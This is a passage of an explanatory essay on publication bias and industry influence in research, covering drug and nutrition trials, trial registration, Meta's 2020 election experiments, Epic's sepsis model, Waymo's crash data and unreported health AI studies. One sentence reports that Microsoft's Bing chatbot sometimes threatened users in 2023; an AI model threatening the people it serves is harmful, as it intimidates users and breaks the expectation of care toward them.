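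On standard quality checks, Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how well they randomised patients, followed them up or reported the planned outcomes. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. If sponsors do bias their trials, they must mostly do it in ways these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

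Sponsored trials could also have more favourable results for an innocent reason. A company that spends its money on the drugs that did best in early tests will sponsor more successful trials than a university that studies a wider range of drugs. Cochrane writes in its summary that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the comparison cannot rule out this explanation.

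In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the paper's own results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). This finding is harder to explain innocently, because a better drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. However, it rests on only six of the 75 papers.

The evidence on harms is weaker still. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on harms. The combined ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely than others to report such results to almost three times as likely. After decades of research on drug company funding, we still know very little about whether it leads studies to understate a product's harms, though we know a fair amount about whether it leads them to overstate the benefits.

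Food studies have the advantage that researchers can hide the sponsor from the people judging the conclusions. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) did this with 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*. Two of the researchers read each article's abstract and discussion without seeing its title, authors or funding, and judged whether its conclusions favoured the drink. A third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions.

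The clearest comparison involved 35 studies that tested a drink or one of its ingredients on people or human tissue. None of the studies funded only by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding, but the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 46. Nearly half of the 206 articles declared no funding source, so Lesser and colleagues could not use them in these comparisons.

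They also noticed that every article with only industry funding dealt with the sponsor's own kind of drink or a competitor's. One would expect this if companies choose questions whose answers they think they will like.

Gary Sacks and colleagues later made a larger but cruder comparison, covering all 1,461 articles that ten leading nutrition journals published in 2018. Scientific American's *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows* reports that about 55% of the articles with industry ties favoured the industry's interests, against less than 10% of the others. But many of the independent articles may have had nothing to do with a commercial product. An article on vitamin levels in newborns, for example, had little chance of favouring a food company. This difference in topic probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

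Some studies find no link between industry funding and positive results. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* looked at three nutrition journals and found that industry-funded studies did not report more positive main results than other studies. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, in surgery, five studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

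Animal studies of statins, a class of heart drug, gave the opposite result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in independent experiments than in company-sponsored ones. A plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates a drug's benefit, while an academic needs a striking result to publish. The company-sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

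Studies of sponsorship also disagree because they count different things. Van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2013) encountered this problem while classifying 472 manuscripts on drug trials, as they describe in *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source*. (Out worked for Teva, a drug company.) If a drug is as safe as a placebo, some researchers call the result positive and others call it null. Some count a free supply of the drug as sponsorship, and others count only money. Anyone comparing studies of AI products will have to make the same decisions, including whether free access to a model counts as sponsorship.

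### A regulator's complete list

All of these comparisons start from published studies. To find out which studies are missing from journals, researchers need a list made before the results were known. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list. A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and later hand over the results, including the raw data. FDA statisticians then run their own analyses.

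Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used this list in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* to study 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. For the older drugs, they worked from paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Their sample included 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the company whether one existed, finally by certified letter.

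| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as positive. The FDA put the success rate at 51%. Eleven of the 48 appeared positive because of selective outcome reporting. In each of these, the outcome that the company had named in advance showed no significant benefit, and the article highlighted a different result. Nine of the eleven articles omitted the planned result.

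The journals also made the drugs look more effective. The average benefit over a placebo, on the standardised scale from the loneliness example, was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. The FDA's figures for just the published trials average 0.37. So the missing trials explain roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way the articles reported their results explains the other 0.04.

A funnel plot might well have failed to show this, because the missing trials were not unusually small. The typical unpublished trial had 146 patients, compared with 153 in the typical published trial.

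This comparison supports a stronger causal claim than the comparisons of sponsors do, because the same companies ran the published and unpublished trials, on the same drugs and at similar sizes. The FDA judged each trial by a plan that existed before the data. It is hard to explain, except by the results themselves, why 37 of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive were published with that result, while only 3 of the other 36 were published with theirs.

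Turner and colleagues could not tell from the comparison whether companies had failed to submit the articles or journals had rejected them. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* responded that a third of the trials the journal published in 2003 had negative results, KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* reports. That suggests at least one leading journal was open to such papers. The comparison also covers only approved drugs and the trials companies ran to win approval, and Turner and colleagues measured how well the drugs worked, not how safe they were.

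### What registration changed

Public trial registries were meant to give everyone a list like the FDA's. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and the rate of registration rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 Congress required many trials to be registered and ordered the registry to add a database of results.

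Antidepressant trials offer a test of whether these changes helped. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as failures, six were not published, and two were combined in one article that presented them as a success. The share of failed trials published as failures rose from 11% to 47%, using the update's slightly revised count of the older trials. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 in effect size.

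In the update's list of trials, eight of the 15 failed trials have a registry number. Journals published six of these openly, and one article combined the other two. Of the seven failed trials without a registry number, six were never published. This pattern is consistent with registration having worked, but five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of it.

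Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but they caution that antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and much bad publicity over unpublished trials, and might have become more open anyway. Their comparison has no control group of drugs that were not subject to the rules.

The results of heart disease trials changed even more sharply. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers who do not have to name their main outcome in advance can choose it after seeing the data. Because a public agency funded these trials, the drop also suggests that such flexible reporting was not limited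 to companies.

Kaplan and Irvin thought registration had contributed to the drop, and they ruled out some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and having a company as co-sponsor made no difference to the results. But ordinary heart care also improved over these decades, so new treatments had less to add. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of better care from the effect of registration.

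Psychologists have tested a stricter remedy, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees, before the results exist, to publish the paper. This stops editors from rejecting a null result and makes it difficult for authors to withhold one. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found that the first hypothesis had support in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

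Many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, and researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it. Among the registered reports on new questions, the success rate was 50%, still far below 96%. Researchers chose the format themselves, however, and may have saved their riskier ideas for it. An experiment that assigned studies to one format or the other would show how much of the gap is due to the format. But self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a success rate of 96% is as hard to believe as the 97% that Sterling found in 1959.

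Registration works less well when nobody compares the published paper with the registered plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks. They found that 58 of the trials had left out planned outcomes or added unplanned ones. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. All five journals had endorsed reporting standards meant to prevent these discrepancies.

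Many researchers have also ignored the law on reporting results. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and for 41% by the deadline. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they have staff to deal with regulators. By 2022, the US government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines for late reporting, and Turner and colleagues describe enforcement as lax.

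Registration does little about design bias, because a company can register a trial with a weak comparison and then report it in full. After an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, Joel Lexchin, who worked on the review, told the Canadian medical journal *CMAJ* that a decade of reforms had not made "any difference" to the bias in industry-funded research. That was too early for a fair test of the 2007 law, but *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results still favoured the sponsor in 92% of those trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding.

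Some reformers would therefore change who distributes the money. Sacks suggests that food companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. Michaels cites the Health Effects Institute as a working example. It studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry.

### Does the comparison with tobacco fit AI?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies influence AI research in the way tobacco companies influenced health research. They asked readers to imagine a big health policy conference where tobacco companies paid for the event and funded many of the speakers, and said that AI researchers attend conferences like that every year. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) reports that at a handful of prestigious universities, 88% of AI faculty and 97% of those working on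 ethics had at some point taken money from a large technology company or worked for one.

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed laws for years by insisting on more evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy will have the same effect. They present unlabelled quotations from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper opposing climate action and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess the subject of each. All three urge caution in similar language, but people who honestly think the evidence is thin would use the same words, so the resemblance is weak evidence of motive.

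Casper and colleagues have stronger evidence on undisclosed interests. They found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not mention five of its 17 authors' ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had other affiliations, but the note did not name them.

The most obvious objection to the comparison with tobacco is that tobacco companies denied the dangers of their product for decades, while some leaders of AI companies talk about the dangers of theirs. AI developers also publish some of their own findings about risk. Hiscott, who thinks the comparison is informative, accepts that this limits it. She also offers a cynical reading, in which AI companies play up the dangers so that regulators will see the companies as the only ones able to manage them.

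Voluntary disclosure could leave gaps even if companies act in good faith. A company can be frank about dramatic future dangers and say little about the failures of a product it sells today. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause.

A second objection is that the science on tobacco was much more settled. When most of the reviews that Barnes and Bero studied came out, official bodies had already concluded that passive smoking causes disease, so a review that found no harm was very probably wrong. There is no comparable conclusion for many of the suspected harms of AI, so a company-funded study that finds no effect of chatbots on loneliness may be right.

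I think this objection succeeds against anyone who treats company-funded AI research as presumptively false.

Company influence cannot be assumed harmless, because it matters most while a question is still open. Casper and colleagues argue that evidence about AI risks is thin partly because companies control so much of it. They want regulators to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks, before deciding whether to restrict any product.

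Barnes and Bero's tobacco comparison would also be difficult to repeat for AI, because researchers would first have to find enough people without industry ties to form a comparison group. In Bero's random sample of journal articles on passive smoking, authors with tobacco ties had written only 6%, and Barnes and Bero could compare 31 reviews by affiliated authors with 75 by unaffiliated ones. The figures of 88% and 97% for AI faculty are based on a much looser definition of ties, which includes any past grant or job, but the difficulty remains.

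## Company-tied and independent studies of deployed AI compared

Social media platforms use AI to choose much of what people see. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three co-authors, uses a stricter definition of industry ties to examine 295 papers in this field from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It counts a paper as having a disclosable tie if any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or published with their employees within the period covered by the journal's own rules, which ranged from three to five years.

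### How common are ties, and where do they lead?

Of the 295 papers, 49% had a disclosable tie, but only 20% had one that readers could have spotted from the paper itself. Of the 227 papers with a declaration of no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The headline figure makes company ties look more extensive than they are, because a single tied author is enough to count a paper. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but if ties were distributed at random, 61% of papers with four authors would include at least one tied author. Past co-authorship also counts as a tie and was the most common kind, though someone who once wrote a paper with a Google engineer may have no obligation to Google.

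However, the count misses much of the company funding. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Support was also concentrated among a few authors. The top tenth had 79% of the total years of funding or collaboration, counting each company separately. Some concentration was inevitable, since four in five authors had no company tie, but authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had one. Holman and Bruner's simulation showed how such a pattern could bias a field if companies picked researchers for their methods. The count cannot show whether they did, because companies may instead seek out people who are already prominent.

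Prominent researchers also edit and review other people's papers. Of 80 academic editors who handled papers in the sample, 34% had a tie, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. None of the published papers disclosed the editors' ties. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors estimate from these figures that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That estimate is less certain than the others because it relies on the assumption that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the few who are named.

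The clearest sign of a skew is in the topics studied. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. In mental health, political behaviour and network analysis, their share was about as expected. A company might well prefer studies of its users' mistakes to studies of its algorithm, but researchers who study user behaviour may also have more reason to seek a company's data.

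None of this shows that tied papers reach more favourable results, because nobody compared the results. Outsiders also cannot check which papers the researchers counted as tied, because the researchers did not release their dataset, saying it would identify individuals. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), Bak-Coleman wants journals to check for ties themselves by auditing the social media research they have published, and to correct the record.

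Company ties are easier to see in research on language technology, the field behind chatbots, because many authors list a company as their employer. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one such author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers. The share peaked at 36% in 2022. The field's main association had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement, so this count would miss a professor with a company grant. Bosten and Kleinberg did not examine the papers' results.

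In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for areas where deployed systems could do serious damage, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 67 company papers on these areas (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output).

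Companies publish little on deployment, but universities do not publish much more. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have produced about 93 papers instead of 67. Accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, made up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the universities'. The keyword search is also crude, because it uses terms such as "hospital" and "clinician" and would miss a medical paper that mentioned only patients.

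Strauss and colleagues think that companies have little incentive to publicise problems with their products, and that universities lack the usage records needed to study those problems. The small gap between the two groups fits that explanation, but the gap could also be small because researchers in both groups find new models more interesting than old products.

### The 2020 election experiments

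Researchers can answer some questions about a platform only with the company's help. In August 2020, Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would let outside academics run experiments on its users during the American presidential election (Facebook, 2020). Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. The company promised not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions.

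Under terms the academics negotiated, the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block any result from publication. The academics took no pay from Meta, and they filed their plans publicly before they had the data.

In an experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with posts in reverse chronological order. People with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

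In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, such posts made up 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight planned measures of political attitudes, and could rule out all but small effects. They acknowledged that three months could not capture the effects of years of use, and that reducing like-minded content might not have the opposite effect of increasing it.

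*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the third experiment, which paid 19,857 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. A randomly assigned 27% received $150 to leave for the six weeks before the election, and the others received $25 to leave for one week. A parallel experiment did the same with 15,585 Instagram users. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout. People who left Facebook also knew less about the news.

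This experiment produced the vote estimate that Bak-Coleman and colleagues give as an example of a result that lost its significance. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden or 2.6% of them not voting. The p-value of 0.015 needed correcting because the researchers had tested eight main outcomes on Facebook. If leaving had no effect on any of them, eight independent tests would still have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

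The researchers registered the threshold on 22 September 2020, before they had any outcomes to look at, so nobody moved it to get rid of this result. They also reported the vote estimate in the paper's abstract, writing that leaving Facebook "may have reduced" net votes for Trump. A company set on burying the estimate would hardly have wanted it there. The fair complaint is that Meta uses a looser standard for benefits in its own research, but that does not count against this paper.

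### What Meta could still control

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat in on about 350 online meetings. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about what happened in them. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think others should copy it.

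Meta paid for the research, kept the raw data on individual users, and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics checked code and could watch Meta's researchers run it. Meta also turned down proposals to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, so the academics could study only variations of what Facebook already offered. These limits are hard to reconcile with the promise not to restrict the academics' questions, or with the claim in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they had "full operational and intellectual independence".

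The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. For one paper, they had asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and Meta had said no. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all and another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta's staff withheld information. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

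The order of the papers also mattered. Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. There were ordinary reasons for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and top journals favour them. But the first papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines that largely cleared Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said they added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought parts of Clegg's statement went further than the papers did, and *Science* also objected to it.

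The findings of later papers have varied more. A 2026 paper found that deceptive networks had reached at least 37 million American Facebook users during the 2020 elections, according to CSMaP's *US 2020 Election Study*. Another paper found that political advertising had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes, according to a Cato Institute summary. The project did publish findings that could embarrass Meta, but those on deceptive networks took almost six years to appear.

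### Sixty-three changes to the control group

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit misinformation about voter fraud. These changes were not part of the project's plans, and they were its most serious problem because the ordinary algorithmic feed was the control condition in the chronological-feed experiment. The academics' paper did not report the changes, though it did warn that results might differ under another ranking system.

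In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate dataset from Meta to examine the effects of the temporary changes. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than before. The original experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the changes could explain a considerable part of that difference.

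A rough calculation suggests how much the changes affected the result. The lower level of untrustworthy content began on 3 November, so it covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the algorithmic feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If the changes had been active for all 91 days, removing their effect would reduce the 41% to 22%. On these assumptions, the usual algorithm still does better than chronological order, but by a smaller margin than readers of the paper would think.

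The calculation is only a rough guide because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge of false claims about the election could also have masked part of the changes' effect, or other events could have caused some of the drop. The deactivation experiment is less affected by the problem because Meta restored its participants' accounts on 4 November.

Accounts differ on who knew about the changes. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed this widely, Courthouse News reported. Meta says it made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the changes secret, which is too strong, and compare them to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. The public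 still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

Meta had an obvious reason to limit false claims about a disputed election, which could explain the changes without any intent to improve the study. The episode still exposes a gap in preregistration, because the academics had to register their plans but nobody required Meta to register changes to the product they were studying. One paper from the project also disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Some departures are unavoidable in a study this complicated, but each gives researchers another choice to make after the plan is fixed.

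González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, responded to a different criticism in a letter to *PNAS*, *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They rejected another article's claim that such research gave industry partners control over how variables were coded, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The project's written terms support the two academics on coding, since the lead academics controlled the analysis, but that control covered only data that Meta was willing to use.

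Researchers have also run deactivation experiments without Meta as a partner. Allcott and Gentzkow ran a smaller one before the 2018 midterm elections and found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation over political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment with Meta ruled out effects larger than 0.04. Meta's involvement might explain the difference, but the same two economists led both experiments, and they offer other explanations, including that a presidential campaign fills people's lives with politics whether or not they use Facebook. The two experiments agreed closely on news knowledge. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during France's 2022 presidential election, also found effects on news knowledge in line with earlier work.

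### A sepsis alarm that outsiders could test

Outsiders can check a company's claims more directly when customers hold the data. Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told customers that the model's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

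In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using. It had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert level their hospital used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the alert threshold would have changed how many patients the model missed and how many false alarms it raised. But the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so this objection cannot explain the fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63.

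A later Michigan study, published in 2024 by Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues, points to a better explanation. They tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays. It scored 0.87 when they used its predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they used only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors order when they already suspect an infection. The model seems to have been picking up signs of the doctors' suspicions, so including late predictions in a test would introduce a design bias that made the model look much more useful than it was.

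Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The original model had a favourable result in at least one outside test, a randomised trial in a Cleveland hospital's emergency department. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. An inaccurate alarm may still speed up treatment if it makes staff check on patients sooner.

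### Waymo's crash rates

By contrast, Waymo's favourable claims about its driverless taxis have held up fairly well. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo's figures for 96 million miles, up to June 2025, show 91% fewer serious crashes.

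Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with the matching report numbers, so readers can check whether it has left any out. The journalist Timothy B. Lee read the reports on the most serious crashes and concluded that other road users had caused most of them. The companies write these reports themselves but can be penalized for omissions. In 2024 Waymo's former rival Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports had not mentioned that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

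The other half of the comparison is harder to check, because the federal reports do not include miles driven and Waymo's own researchers built the estimates for human drivers. They raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. This adjustment favors Waymo but cannot account for the result, since an 80% reduction against the adjusted rate would still be a 71% reduction against the unadjusted one.

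Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re supplied the human figures from its own records, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it is not independent.

A record of 56.7 million miles is too short to compare death rates, because human drivers in the United States are involved in only a little over one death per 100 million miles. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software.

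### Do company ties make results more favourable?

Epic's figures were too optimistic, while Waymo's look broadly right, though outsiders can check only part of them. In the election project, Meta's influence is easiest to see in which experiments the academics could run and what data they could use. There is little sign that it interfered with the numbers they reported. For both Epic and Waymo, someone outside the company had records to compare with its claims. Without the Michigan hospital's records, Epic's figures might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

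Three prominent cases cannot give an average, however, and they became prominent partly because their results were striking, which is itself a form of publication bias. To measure the direction of bias in research on generative AI, someone would have to collect many company-tied and independent studies of the same question and compare their results, ideally hiding the sponsors from the people comparing them, as Lesser and colleagues did with studies of drinks. The counts by Bosten and Kleinberg and by Strauss and colleagues measure only who writes the papers and what the papers are about.

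There may not yet be enough papers to tell whether company ties make favourable results more likely. Suppose they make such results 1.27 times as likely, as sponsorship did in the Cochrane review of drugs and devices, and that half of independent studies are favourable. Researchers would then need about 200 studies of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Strauss and colleagues found only 67 company papers across all their high-risk areas, and those papers address many different questions. A couple of dozen papers would be enough to detect a bias as large as the one in reviews of passive smoking, but a bias the size of the one in the Cochrane review could easily go unnoticed.

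## Counting AI studies and audits that never reported

The 67 company papers that Strauss and colleagues collected are the ones the companies chose to publish. Counting the unpublished studies requires a list of studies made before anyone knew the results, like the FDA's. A list made afterwards is no substitute, because a vendor asked which studies it has run can leave out an embarrassing one as easily as it can keep one out of a journal.

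Usable lists exist for a few kinds of deployed AI. Researchers have entered many health AI studies in a public registry, Europe certifies radiology software before vendors can sell it, and New York City orders employers to publish audits of their hiring software. (A list of released chatbots would similarly show which ones came without a system card, the developer's public report on a model's tests and known risks.)

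Checking such a list shows how many studies are missing, but not whether they are missing because of their findings. Suppose researchers finish 316 studies, half of them favourable to the product, and publish 65. If they publish both kinds at the same rate, about half of the published studies will be favourable, and readers will get a fair picture from a small sample. If they publish 48 favourable studies and 17 others, 74% of the published studies will be favourable. The count is 65 out of 316 in both cases.

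### Health AI studies on a public registry

The totals in that example come from *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025). The team searched ClinicalTrials.gov for studies that mentioned AI or machine learning and found 842 that had started and finished between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 316 finished before 2021, which gave the researchers who ran them at least three years to report.

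| Studies completed before 2021 | Number | Results on the registry within three years | In a journal | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 316 | 7.0% | 16.5% | 20.6% |
| Trials | 136 | 11.0% | 25.0% | 30.1% |
| Randomised trials | 74 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 36.5% |

Nearly four in five studies had no disclosed results. Even among randomised trials, which are expensive and which journals like to publish, almost two-thirds had none.

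Companies published their completed studies almost as often as universities did. Among all completed studies, including recent ones that had had less time, 13.7% of those sponsored by companies appeared in a journal within three years, compared with 15.1% of those sponsored by universities and 12.4% of those sponsored by hospitals. The numbers are small, so the true rate for companies could be anywhere from about eight percentage points below the rate for universities to about six above it. Still, the figures count against the simple explanation that companies, unlike universities, bury unwelcome results on a large scale.

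Similar publication rates do not rule out selective publication by companies. A company and a university could each publish one study in seven, with the company choosing the most flattering one and the university publishing whichever one a doctoral student had time to write up. A company that expects unfavorable results may also leave a study unregistered if no law requires registration.

Reporting differed more visibly by regulation than by type of sponsor. Of the 59 FDA-regulated studies, 24% had results on the registry within three years, compared with 4% of the rest. The regulated studies also appeared in journals more often, so they may simply have been more serious projects.

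AI trials reported results less often than trials in several other fields. Maru and colleagues compare the 30.1% of AI trials that reported with 60.7% of cancer trials, which had only two years to report, and 46.3% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which had two and a half. They suggest that many of the other trials were required to report, and that much AI research was exploratory and so harder to publish.

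Some of the apparently missing studies were probably published. The search relied on each study's registration number, so it could miss a paper that gave the number only in the main text. A paper also had to mention AI in its title, abstract or keywords. The search excluded preprints (papers posted online before peer review), although computer scientists use them heavily. When Maru and colleagues looked for preprints separately, they found only eight more studies, which raised the disclosure rate for all 842 from 17.7% to 18.6%. But that search also depended on registration numbers, which computer scientists might not think to include in a preprint.

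Not all of these studies tested AI products. Some used AI only as a method, as when a team uses machine learning to sort patients' blood samples. The count is therefore evidence about reporting habits in health AI research, but it cannot show what share of safety studies of deployed products went unreported.

### A slower search by hand

A more thorough search can find many more papers. In *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health*, Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2018) examined 556 randomised trials of health websites, text messages, apps and similar tools, completed between April 2010 and April 2013. They searched for publications by registration number, then by hand using trial details and researchers' names. They counted a trial as published only if an article reported at least one of its main outcomes. 150 of the trials (27%)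 were still unpublished almost five years or more after completion.

That is far better than the figure for randomised AI trials, but the two are hard to compare because Al-Durra and colleagues allowed more time for results to appear, searched more thoroughly and studied an older technology. Still, the difference suggests that a quick automated search after three years will overstate how much research is never reported.

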